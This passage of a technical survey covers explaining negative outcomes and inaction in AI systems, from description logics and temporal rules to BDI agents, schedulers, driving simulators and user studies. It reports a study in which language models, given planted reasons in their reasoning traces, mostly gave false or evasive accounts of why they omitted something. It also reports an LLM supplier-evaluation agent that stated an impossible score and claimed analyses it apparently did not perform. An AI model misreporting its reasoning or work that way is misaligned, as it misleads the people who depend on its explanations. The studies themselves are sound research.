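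For the two applicants, θ is "flag", θ′ is "no flag", and χ is "adequate income and no credit history". The answer is that both have an adequate income and no credit history, but only she has a flag. It leaves out the guarantors because they made no difference without a credit history. The shared part, χ, shows why the flag was decisive, since the flag would not have mattered if she had had a credit history.

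In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) ask "why is a in this class and b not?" in description logic, a family of languages used in medical ontologies such as SNOMED CT to define classes and work out which individuals belong to them. In their example, a candidate gets an interview if she is qualified and has published in a journal. A candidate is qualified if she leads a research group or has funding, and a postdoc cannot lead a group. Alice leads a group, has funding and has published in the journal AIJ. Bob is a postdoc who has published at the AAAI conference.

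Explained separately, Alice got an interview because she published in a journal and leads a group, while Bob would have got one if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. These answers don't match, because one cites leadership and the other funding. Koopmann and colleagues instead fill in a single pattern for both people. It has a common part, "published somewhere", and a difference, "that place is a journal, and the person has funding". The formal conditions are roughly:

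1. The whole pattern would guarantee an interview for either person.
2. All of it follows from the knowledge base for Alice, and the common part does for Bob.
3. No part of Alice's version is superfluous.
4. If Bob's version contradicts recorded facts, the explanation lists a minimal set of facts that would have to go.

The last condition matters if only group leaders count as qualified. Bob would then have to lead a group, which he cannot do as a postdoc, so the explanation lists "Bob is a postdoc" as a conflict.

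The explanation also depends on whether it may use derived facts. Suppose professors are qualified, and qualified nominees get a job offer. The knowledge base records that Alice is a professor and a nominee, and that Bob is qualified, but not why he is. Only Alice gets an offer. Using only recorded facts, the difference is that Alice is a professor and a nominee, which wrongly suggests that Bob needed to be a professor. With derived facts, both are qualified, and the difference is that only Alice is a nominee.

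Koopmann and colleagues phrase the interview answer as "Alice's publication is at a journal and Bob's is not". This is a stronger claim than the logic supports. A description logic treats a statement as established only if it holds in every situation that fits the knowledge base, and it does not treat a statement as false just because it is unrecorded. AAAI is in fact a conference, but nothing in the example's knowledge base rules out that it is a journal, or that Bob has funding. It would be more accurate to say that the knowledge base does not establish that AAAI is a journal or that Bob has funding.

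*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds questions about one individual and two classes, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert. For questions about two people, its method takes one justification of Alice's result, replaces her name with Bob's, and checks which of the resulting facts are missing. This can make the answer much simpler. In knowledge bases constructed for the paper, the number of smallest justifications for Alice's result doubles with every step of the derivation, but the only smallest contrastive explanation is that she has the starting property and Bob lacks it.

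The drawback is that Bob's explanation covers only the way Alice qualified. In the hiring example, Alice qualifies as an AI expert by publishing on machine learning. The preferred explanation is that Bob hasn't published on it, although working in the field would also have qualified him. Bob learns how he differs from Alice but not about what may be an easier way to get hired.

### How hard the explanations are to compute

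Exact explanations can take a very long time to find. Geibinger and colleagues show that their two-case problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe to be harder than the familiar NP-complete problems. For description logic, Koopmann and colleagues studied how hard it is to check that a given explanation is the best of its kind:

| What makes it the best | Simple logic (EL⊥) | Richer logic (ALC) |
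|---|---|---|
| No explanation has a strictly smaller difference | Polynomial time | ExpTime-complete |
| The difference has the fewest facts | coNP-complete | ExpTime-complete |
| Minimal conflicts, invented individuals allowed | ExpTime-complete | coNExpTime-complete |
| Minimal conflicts, no invented individuals | coNP-complete | ExpTime-complete |

Only the first entry is efficient in the worst case. An invented individual is someone or something that the knowledge base doesn't name, such as an unspecified funder for Bob. An explanation may need exponentially many invented individuals to avoid conflicts, so the least contradictory explanation can be far too long to read.

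Conflicts were rare in practice. Koopmann and colleagues tested a prototype on 14 knowledge bases in the simple logic and 67 in a richer one, with up to 50 randomly generated questions each. On average, it answered about 35 of the 50 within a ten-minute limit. Answers took an average of 3 seconds in the simple logic and 9 in the richer one, though some took several minutes. The difference averaged fewer than two facts, and the common part less than half a fact. Most explanations had little or nothing in common, so the tests are only weak evidence that a shared pattern is useful.

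Mahmood and colleagues' method took 0.4 seconds on average on 41 knowledge bases. Each explanation included about one missing fact, and conflicts occurred in 4 percent of cases. They tested only questions about two individuals, which are the easy kind. For questions about two classes, deciding whether an explanation below a given size exists is NP-complete even in the simple logic EL. Neither team asked people whether the explanations helped.

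### What carries over to learned models

The definitions of sufficient sets and repairs, and the duality between them, do not depend on rules, so they apply to any classifier, including a neural network. In the loan program, a person can confirm a sufficient set by checking that it blocks each rule. We can't list the routes to an outcome for a black box, so someone has to try every combination of the remaining features. With 10 features in the set, that takes 1,048,576 runs if there are 30 yes-or-no features in total, and 2⁹⁰ runs, too many to carry out, if there are 100.

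Scoring each feature doesn't avoid the difficulty. Bertossi discusses causal responsibility, which gives a feature the score 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other features that must change before changing that one alters the output. The applicant with four failed conditions would get a score of 1/2 for each. Computing these scores is intractable in general, even when every feature is yes or no. Some learned models are easier to analyse because researchers can translate them into logic. Bertossi mentions decision trees and binary neural networks, which researchers can encode as certain Boolean circuits.

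Repairs are much easier to confirm, since a single run shows whether a change alters the output. Because of the duality, each confirmed repair can also test other explanations. If a tool reports that a set of features guaranteed a negative result, and a repair changes only features outside that set, the report is false. For example, a bright pair in the corner of the seven-by-seven scan could show that the net of dark cells did not guarantee a negative result.

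## Explaining why an agent did not act

A lender's program refuses an application once, but a vehicle that fails to brake could have started braking at any point for several seconds. Explaining why it didn't brake at one of those points leaves open why it didn't brake a moment later. The explanation therefore has to cover every moment when the vehicle could have started braking, or at least every moment when braking would still have helped.

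The reason may also change along the way. At least five kinds of reason can keep an agent from acting, and each calls for a different repair:

| Reason | For a vehicle that did not brake | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| The option never came up | The sensors reported nothing ahead, so the software never considered braking | The options the software generated |
| A precondition failed | The software detected something, but with too low a score | The scores and the threshold |
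| Another goal took priority | A lorry was close behind, and the software ranked avoiding a rear-end collision higher | The ranking of the options |
| A rule forbade it | The software may not brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator | The rules in force |
| The vehicle tried and failed | The software sent the command, but the brakes did not respond | The command log and the wheel speeds |

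A bystander can't tell these causes apart, and one accident can involve several. For example, the sensors might detect nothing for two seconds, then detect an obstacle with too low a score to trigger braking, and the brakes might fail once the score is high enough. An investigator who looked only at the brakes would leave most of the delay unexplained.

A record of the vehicle's actions alone isn't enough to tell the reasons apart. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype that answers a robot user's why-questions from a trace, a record of events in the run of the agent's program. It extends earlier debugging work to cover the step where the program generates the plans that apply to its situation. A trace that includes this step can show whether a plan was never generated or was generated but passed over for another.

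### Six frames without braking

Suppose a vehicle brakes only after three successive camera frames in which its detector gives an obstacle a score of at least 0.80. It does not brake during these six frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| At least 0.80? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Four of the six scores are above the threshold, and so is their average, 0.813. "The detector wasn't confident enough" would therefore be a misleading explanation.

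The vehicle could have started braking after any of four three-frame windows: frames 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5, or 4 to 6. Frame 3 is in the first three windows and frame 6 is in the last, so the low scores in these two frames guarantee that the vehicle does not brake, whatever the other four scores are. Neither low score is enough alone, because frames 4 to 6 could all be high when frame 3 is low, and frames 1 to 3 could all be high when frame 6 is low.

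Raising the score to 0.80 in either frame 3 or frame 6 would have made the vehicle brake after that frame. These are the only two smallest repairs, and frames 3 and 6 together are the only smallest sufficient set.

A tool that looks for the smallest change would choose frame 6, which missed the threshold by 0.01, over frame 3, which missed it by 0.05. But if the vehicle had to start braking by frame 5 to stop in time, raising the score in frame 6 would come too late. With "braking by frame 5" as the foil, only the first three windows matter, and the low score in frame 3 explains the failure by itself. Anyone who asks why a vehicle did not brake should therefore specify the deadline for braking.

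This example has a single answer because the vehicle came close to braking. If all six scores had been low, as on an empty road, several answers would have tied, as in the all-dark scan. Six different pairs of frames would each have been sufficient, and there would have been four smallest repairs of three frames each.

Explanations also get longer as the video does. Ten seconds at 30 frames a second contain 100 non-overlapping three-frame windows, and a sufficient set must include a frame below 0.80 from each, so it has at least 100 frames. A person would rather hear "the score never stayed at 0.80 or above for three frames in a row". Unlike "no cell is bright", this summary may well be new information to the person asking, because they probably don't know about the three-frame rule.

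### Rules about time

Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, define such explanations for any rule written in a standard logic of time. A trace, in this logic, lists which events happen at each of a fixed number of moments. Besides "and", "or" and "not", a rule can use X ("at the next moment"), F ("at this or some later moment") and G ("at every moment from now on"). With "high" for a score of at least 0.80, the condition for braking is

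F (high ∧ X high ∧ X X high).

The method locks some observations from the trace and lets the rest vary. An observation can be an event that happened or one that did not. Locking a sufficient set leaves only traces that violate the rule, and unlocking a repair allows at least one trace that satisfies it. Fionda and colleagues prove that the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations also holds for traces, and that the repairs are the same as the causes of a violation in an earlier account based on Halpern's definition.

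On the six frames, locking "not high" at frames 3 and 6 makes it impossible to meet the braking condition, and unlocking either one makes it possible. But the logic no longer contains the scores, so it treats 0.79 and 0.75 alike.

Because the length of the trace is fixed, the end of the record can look like a failure to act. In Fionda and colleagues' example, a delivery agent must charge at the moment after its battery runs low. One trace has only two moments, and the battery is low at the second. This counts as a violation because there is no third moment at which the agent could charge. An investigator might conclude that the agent neglected to charge when in fact the recording stopped. The logic also has a weaker version of "next", under which an action due after the end of the trace does not count as missed. This version is probably the better choice for logs cut off at an arbitrary point.

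The researchers tested the method on 3,422 explanation problems from six real event logs, including one on the treatment of sepsis patients. They used software to learn the rules from each log, then asked why each trace broke or followed them. With a ten-second limit on computing time, the program found every explanation for about 30 percent of the problems. On average, it found the first sufficient set in 0.09 seconds and the first repair in about one second. Among the problems it finished, the median sufficient set had 4 to 6 observations, depending on the log, and the median repair had 12 to 20.

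An artificial test from the same paper suggests why repairs can be so much harder to present. Suppose 12 triggers each require a response at the next moment, and none of the responses comes. There are 12 sufficient sets, each pairing a trigger with its missing response. But there are 4,096 repairs, because a repair can either remove the trigger or add the response in each of the 12 cases. When an agent has failed to act on many occasions, a report that lists the sufficient sets is therefore shorter than one that lists the repairs.

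Sometimes an agent does not act because no course of action would meet its instructions. Suppose the delivery agent must charge after its battery runs low, is forbidden to charge, and starts with a low battery. No trace can satisfy all three conditions, so the conflict between them is the explanation, as in the telecommunications network. Fionda and colleagues distinguish explaining why every trace must fail from their own question of why a particular trace failed, which a sufficient set answers.

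### Coffee from the kitchen

A temporal rule specifies what should happen, but not why an agent chose something else. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that keep explicit beliefs about their situation, goals and plans they have committed to, so their choices can be traced. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses this structure to answer questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?"

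The method works on a goal-plan tree. The top of the tree is a goal, and each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. Some goals require all their branches, possibly in a fixed order, while others require only one. A branch can have a condition that must hold before the agent may choose it.

In Winikoff's running example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. It takes its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Asked why it took its own card, the program gives six reasons:

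- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds the point where the two options branch and drops the reasons for everything above it. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card to a colleague's.

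The filter works less well when the question is about something the agent did not do. Suppose someone asks why the agent took its card instead of going to Ann's office. These options split at the top of the tree, so there are no reasons above them to drop. Winikoff's definition also keeps the reasons concerning every alternative at that split, including the shop. It therefore returns all six reasons again, although "Ann was not in her office" is a complete answer. The method explains the chosen action and uses the foil to filter the reasons. To explain why the foil did not happen, it would also have to drop the reasons that concern neither the foil nor what blocked it.

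The tree can distinguish some of the five kinds of reason for inaction. It represents a condition that did not hold as a failed precondition, and a preference as a priority. If the tree contains no branch for F, the option never came up, and the right answer is that the agent has no such plan. The method doesn't cover an action that the agent tried without success, because Winikoff counts F as a valid foil only if the agent did not do it but could have. The tree must also contain X, so "Why did you keep driving instead of braking?" has an answer only if the programmer made "keep driving" an action.

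### Full explanations and no explanations

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much the filter shortens explanations, and compared the full and contrastive explanations for each action and each valid foil. Once full explanations exceeded ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

Winikoff then ran an online experiment. Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. Each person read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations of what the system did, another got contrastive ones, and the third got none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

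| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Full compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4 | Not asked |
| Trust in the system | Higher with contrastive, for both systems | No significant difference |
| Belief that the system did the right thing | Higher with contrastive in scenarios 1 and 2 | Lower with full in scenarios 3 and 4 |
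| Sense of understanding | Higher with contrastive in scenario 2 | Not compared |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not compared |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that in two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less likely to think the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. People who read a contrastive explanation did not differ significantly from those who read none.

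Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. He also writes that full explanations reduced trust, which is more than the data support. Median trust was lower with a full explanation than with none for both systems, but the difference was not significant. The paper is also inconsistent about which system had the median of 3.0 and which had 3.17. Even the result about correct behaviour would not be significant after a simple correction for testing six scenarios. The p-values were 0.010 and 0.012, and the correction would require a value below about 0.008.

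Scenario 3 is the most instructive for questions about inaction. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation used throwing the pancake as the foil, so the filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Most people preferred the full explanation here, and Winikoff thinks they may have had a different foil in mind. They may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting. He recommends letting users state the foil.

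The experiment is only indirect evidence about negative explanations, because every scenario described something the system did. Winikoff cites an earlier study on autonomous vehicles that is closer to the braking question. In that study, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve participants' understanding, but they did make participants better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

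### The nurse who was not on the day shift

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) start from an action the agent did not take. Their agent schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies, most of which are nurses' preferences. Violating a preference adds 3 penalty points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 plus the number of missing nurses. The agent looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

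One question is "Why was Howard not scheduled for the Day shift on February 8, 2024?" To answer it, the program adds a condition that Howard must have that shift, computes a new schedule, and lists the policies the new schedule violates. In this case, another nurse, Yanni, would have to work the night shift although she prefers days.

Penalties make it hard to distinguish two of the five reasons for inaction, that a rule forbade the action and that another goal took priority. In this system, breaking even a strict prohibition only adds points, so both reasons mean that acting would have led to a higher penalty. An explanation should therefore give the number of points. The distinction hardly matters for a preference about shifts, but one of the paper's sample policies obliges a self-driving car to stop when pedestrians are crossing. If the car drove on, someone would need to know whether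 another policy outweighed that one.

More seriously, the answer about Howard includes the unproven claim that "all possible schedules would violate policies" if he had the day shift. The search took too long, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. That schedule shows only that one way of giving Howard the day shift upsets Yanni. According to a note at the end, other schedules might violate different policies, but the note leaves out the possibility that some might violate none.

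A direct test is to ask the solver for a schedule that puts Howard on the day shift and is at least as good as the original. If it finds one, Yanni's preference was not the reason. In that case, nothing prevented Howard from having the shift, and the solver happened to return another schedule that was just as good. This is quite possible, because Howard has no recorded preferences. It would be a sixth kind of reason for inaction, which the program cannot report.

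Merhout and Inclezan showed their explanations to 12 people. Nine immediately said the explanation about Howard made sense, and the other three agreed after rereading it. But five wanted more information, and one asked for all the reasons instead of the note. People can evidently find an explanation clear even when its main claim is unproven.

### Crashes on a simulated track

Many vehicles have no goal-plan tree or written policies because a neural network learned to drive them. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, treat such a system as a black box. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. When the car crashes, they remove some of the obstacles and rerun the simulation, much as ReX covers parts of an image. An explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that causes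 the same crash on an otherwise empty track.

They found that applying the method for images unchanged would give wrong answers, for two main reasons. First, a car that crashes early never encounters the obstacles at the far end, so the explanation must include only obstacles that the car's sensors observed. Second, when an obstacle is removed, the car may still crash, but somewhere else. That is a different failure, so someone has to define which crashes count as the same. The researchers treat two crashes as the same if the car hit the same obstacle.

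The first restriction needs care when the question is about inaction. If a car didn't brake for a pedestrian because a parked van hid her from its sensors, the explanation has to account for her absence from the sensor record. The method could still name the van, since removing it would reveal her.

In 32 crashes with 6 to 15 obstacles, the median explanation included two or three obstacles. With 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A search that first used 200 trial runs to rank the obstacles by estimated influence took 399 runs and found explanations of the same size.

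Identifying a small set of obstacles that reproduces a crash may not help prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore add "necessary" explanations, the smallest sets of obstacles whose removal from the full track changes the outcome. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing both 1 and 3 does. Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but only because the car hits that one.

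For the braking rule, one could compute the repairs from the sufficient sets. Yaacov and colleagues point out that this does not work here, because "sufficient" has a weaker meaning. Frames 3 and 6 prevented braking whatever the other frames contained. The three obstacles cause the crash when the rest of the track is empty, but another obstacle might make the car steer away from them. The paper's introduction describes such a set as causing the failure even if the other elements change, but the formal definition does not guarantee this.

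The definition of "necessary" is also weaker than the word suggests. The outcome counts as changed if the car no longer fails in the same way, so removing the obstacles named in a necessary explanation may replace one crash with another. Someone who wants to know why the car did not finish the course should check that it finishes once those obstacles are gone.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators. In every setting, it needed fewer runs than trying every combination, though in the more realistic simulator the difference was sometimes small. They also used it to generate counterfactual scenes by moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. With 400 runs per crash, these scenes were closer to the original in almost every setting than those from two other methods.

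Neither paper's causal model includes time, so the explanations name obstacles but not the moment when the car should have turned. Elimelech and colleagues leave a model with temporal order to future work. The explanations also don't show which of the five reasons applied. For example, if removing a parked van prevents a crash, the network may have failed to detect what was behind the van, or may have detected it but given the van priority.

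### What a log leaves out

In *XABPs*, Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025) set out a research agenda for business processes that run with little or no human involvement. The seventh of their 14 challenges is to explain why certain behaviour did not occur. They state, without giving evidence, that this is harder than explaining behaviour that did occur, because it requires knowledge about the behaviour that did not occur. They suggest that causal analysis might help.

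Whether inaction is harder to explain than action depends on whether the investigator has the rule that the agent followed. It is plausibly harder with only an event log. The log has a line for each approval that someone issued but none for an approval that never came, so the investigator needs another source to know that one was possible. With the braking rule, explaining why a vehicle braked means naming three frames with high scores, while explaining why it did not brake over the six frames above means naming only two.

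Fettke and colleagues also built a language-model agent that evaluates companies applying to become suppliers, and its sample output is a negative explanation. Its instructions are to score each application from 0 to 10 on price (30 percent of the total), timeline (25 percent), compliance (25 percent) and reputation (20 percent). A fictional company called GreenBox Logistics scored 5, 4, 3 and 4. Its weighted total was 4.05, below the threshold of 5, so the agent recommended not going ahead without major revisions. The agent explained that adding the missing compliance documents would raise the total to 6.3.

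That figure is impossible. Compliance counts for a quarter of the total, so going from 3 to a perfect 10 would add 1.75 and bring the total to 5.8. The agent was right that better compliance could be enough, since a compliance score of 6.8 would bring the total to the threshold. But it also listed a shorter timeline as a required improvement, which GreenBox would not need with that compliance score.

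According to the output, these numbers come from causal inference and a SHAP-style analysis, but the arithmetic makes it doubtful that the agent did either correctly. Fettke and colleagues use the example to illustrate the format of an explanation, and they expect a more robust system to leave the scoring to a dedicated tool. GreenBox could catch the error only if it knew the weights, which are in the agent's instructions but not in the explanation GreenBox received.

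## Testing a negative explanation and its use to people

GreenBox had only the explanation to rely on. Someone who can rerun a system can also test its explanations by changing the input and seeing whether the outcome matches what the explanation implies. Checks for sufficiency, necessity, realism and stability cover most of what can go wrong.

### Sufficiency

Researchers can test whether the named absences are enough to keep the outcome negative by holding them fixed, varying everything else, and counting how often the outcome stays negative. Suppose an explanation of the all-dark nine-cell scan names m dark cells, and each of the other cells is independently bright with probability 0.1. The result is still "nothing found" only if all the unnamed cells are dark, which has probability 0.9^(9−m).

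| Dark cells named | Result stays "nothing found" | Share of findings ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 65.6% | 43.9% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

A short explanation is therefore less reliable. Two cells are easy to remember, but when only those two are fixed, the result changes more than half the time.

The middle column overstates the value of short explanations, because an explanation that names no cells already scores 38.7 percent. The last column corrects for this by measuring the share of findings that disappear when the named cells are dark. The correction matters most when findings are rare. If each cell is bright with probability 0.001, keeping a single named cell dark leaves the result negative in 99.2 percent of cases but rules out only 11 percent of the findings.

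Brevity isn't always expensive. Under the rule that needs a bright two-by-two block, naming the dark centre alone scores 100 percent.

For a real classifier, nobody can calculate these numbers, so the tester has to sample. If 300 altered copies produce no finding, she can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. If some copies produce a finding, she should keep them because they show what the explanation left out.

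### Necessity

The next check is to add each named feature to the input and see whether the outcome changes. In the nine-cell scan, adding any named cell changes the outcome, but so does adding any unnamed cell. The tester should therefore also add a few features that the explanation doesn't mention. If those change the outcome just as easily, the explanation lists only some of the reasons and should be labeled as partial.

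A genuine reason can fail this check. Under the two-by-two rule, a dark centre guarantees "nothing found", yet brightening only the centre of the all-dark scan changes nothing, because a block needs three more bright cells. It helps to vary the named feature together with the unnamed ones, while keeping any other named features fixed. Some of the scans altered this way contain a bright block, so the centre belongs in the explanation. If the outcome never changed, the feature would be superfluous.

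An empty answer may be accurate, so a tester shouldn't mark a method down for returning one without checking. Amgoud and Cooper include guaranteed existence among their criteria for comparing types of counterfactual. Credulous sufficient reasons (additions that work only alongside this input's other features) meet this criterion, but necessary reasons don't. However, a guaranteed answer can name a feature that nobody can change, such as age, and it can be one of many. For one query in their running example, global necessary reasons give one explanation and global sufficient reasons give eight.

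### Realism

Both checks depend on altered inputs, which may never occur in practice. Suppose that in real scans a bright streak always fills a whole row. Three dark cells, one in each row, guarantee "nothing found" on every real scan. But if the tester brightens each of the other six cells independently with probability 0.1, the same explanation scores 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. The other 47 percent of the altered scans all contain a partly bright row, which never occurs in a real scan. A clinician could reasonably accept the explanation, while an engineer worried about a faulty scanner could reasonably reject it.

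A common way to check whether an altered input is realistic is to measure its distance from the nearest real input. This works badly for negative results, because a clear scan with one added speckle is extremely close to a real scan, the original. The tester should instead compare the altered input with real inputs from the new class, which in this example are scans with tumors. If only a few of those are on file, even a realistic tumor may look unusual, and the tester needs someone who knows tumors to judge it.

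### Stability

An explanation should not change much when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as when the same patient is scanned again a minute later. Repeating the search from different starting points is also worthwhile. If a method breaks the nine-way tie at random, two runs will pick the same cell only one time in nine, so they will usually reveal the tie. The tester should also try other baselines, because three ways of covering parts of a stroke scan produced three different results.

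Changes that are bound to happen, such as a person getting older, can make a counterfactual invalid. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a bank applicant who is refused and then given a counterfactual, a nearby data point that the model approves. She sets out to make the change and assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. This would be reasonable if the boundary between approval and refusal were simple, but it is wrong for the complex model in the example. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation with an interpretation that is valid for that model. A simpler precaution is to rerun the counterfactual with the applicant's age raised by one, two and three years before giving it to her.

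Stability is the weakest of the four checks. A program that named the centre cell for every clear scan would be perfectly stable.

### When there is nothing to outline

For positive results, researchers often measure how much an explanation overlaps with a region that a person has outlined, as in the tests of ReX on brain tumors. A clear scan has no tumor to outline. A person could reasonably outline the whole brain, since a tumor could have been anywhere, but then any method could get a perfect score by returning the whole brain.

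A radiologist could outline the suspicious places instead. The overlap would then measure how well the explanation matches her judgment of where to look, but the classifier may not have treated those places as suspicious. If the classifier missed a tumor, she could outline it, but the overlap would be an even worse measure, because the true explanation may be that the classifier didn't respond to anything there.

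A system whose reason for the negative result is already known can replace the outline. The nine-cell scan and the network that looks for a green pixel are both such systems. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers edited that reasoning to include a reason for omitting something, then asked the model why it had omitted it. In one illustration, the omitted item was Einstein, and the inserted reason was concern about how pseudoscientists use his name.

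They sorted the answers by whether the model disclosed the planted reason, gave a specific but false one, or avoided giving any. To count as false, an answer had to contradict both the planted reason and what the model normally did. The paper's example of an evasive answer is "My selection reflects multiple factors and preferences." The model did not usually disclose the planted reason, as the title suggests. Evasive answers are harder for a tester who doesn't know the planted reason, because they mention nothing that she could add, remove or hold fixed.

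### What people learn from a comparison

An explanation can pass every check and still not help the person who asked for it. In an early comparison, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), more than 200 participants saw examples of how a system operated, with various kinds of automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of their understanding. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it did not behave differently led to poorer understanding, although participants still performed adequately, perhaps because readers had to work out what the system does from a description of what it did not do.

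A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with help from a simulated AI that was right 71 percent of the time, then five more alone. One group did all 24 tasks without help.

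Some participants read only the reasons for the AI's choice. Others read why that choice was better than a particular alternative, called the foil, and so learned why the AI had not recommended it. For a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that pilates did more for flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle. The researchers had picked resistance training as the foil using a second model, trained on the choices of people who had no AI help. In other groups, the foil was random or was the participant's own earlier choice.

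| What participants received | Correct during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 54% | 41% |
| Comparison with their own earlier choice | 57% | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted human choice | 56% | 47% |

People learned significantly more when the explanation compared the AI's choice with the predicted choice than when it only gave reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02). They also learned more than with a random foil, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Comparing the AI's choice with the participant's own did not help people learn significantly more than the reasons alone. These results adjust for how well people did at the start.

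The gap between the top row and the others may be slightly too large, because Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20 percent from the AI groups but describe no such rule for the group without AI. This doesn't affect the comparisons among the AI groups.

None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants in every group followed it more than half the time, and only 14 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 29 percent for people without help on the same tasks. The design made this worse because the AI's wrong suggestions were the mistakes people were most likely to make anyway, and the foil was an even poorer choice. The explanation could correctly show why the suggestion was better than the foil without mentioning the right answer. Similarly, a program could miss a tumor in one place and give a clinician a convincing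 explanation of why there was none in another.

Participants also couldn't tell how much they had learned. Their scores afterwards were unrelated to how competent they felt (a correlation of 0.01), so ratings can't replace a test of understanding. This limits what the trust and preference ratings for the pancake robot can show. People who had to commit to an answer first felt less competent and less free than those who saw the comparison before deciding. Designers who follow the 2020 recommendation to let users state their own foil should probably let them ask a question without making them defend a choice.

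The foil in this experiment was always one specific exercise. We do not yet know how people respond to an explanation of "nothing found", where the foil could be almost anything.

### What people read into the gaps

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of 200 people, found that readers fill in what an explanation leaves unspecified and are overconfident in their wrong inferences. For example, lay readers often treat a counterfactual as a ranking of features by importance. Negative explanations leave out more than most, so a counterfactual that names only the centre of the all-dark scan is especially easy to misread.

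*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) looks at how these inferences arise. The researchers interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score changes with one feature. People generally read what the explanations contained correctly. When the researchers asked for something an explanation could not supply, people often made up assumptions about how the explanation worked and answered from those. Some used the curves to judge which feature was most important, which the curves can't establish.

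Giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that says what the current explanation covers and why the inference doesn't follow, and only then gives one that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize unsupported inferences. The study used attributions and curves but not counterfactuals, which are the explanations people most often get for a negative outcome, so its result may not apply to them.

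*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, by Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, proposes pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. The second explanation should add new information and repeat little of the first, but share enough context for readers to combine the two. It may be broader or more detailed than the first. For example, an attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient wrongly concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by recommending lower blood pressure and more exercise. The counterfactual alone might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the attribution corrects.

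Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested the pairs on people, but the nine-cell scan supports the idea. Equal attribution scores for all nine cells would correct the impression that the centre is special. The counterfactual would show whether a finding takes one bright cell or nine, which can be unclear from the scores.

The same paper argues that listing an explanation's limits is impractical because there are too many of them. This is true of a complete list, but the later chatbot waits until someone makes a particular wrong inference and addresses only that one. Someone writing an explanation in advance can instead guess the most likely mistake and address it. For the all-dark scan, this would take one more sentence: "Any of the other eight cells would also have changed the result."

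### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The lender must include the principal reasons, and saying that she fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. This rules out answers that merely restate the output, as "no region looks like a tumor to the classifier" nearly does.

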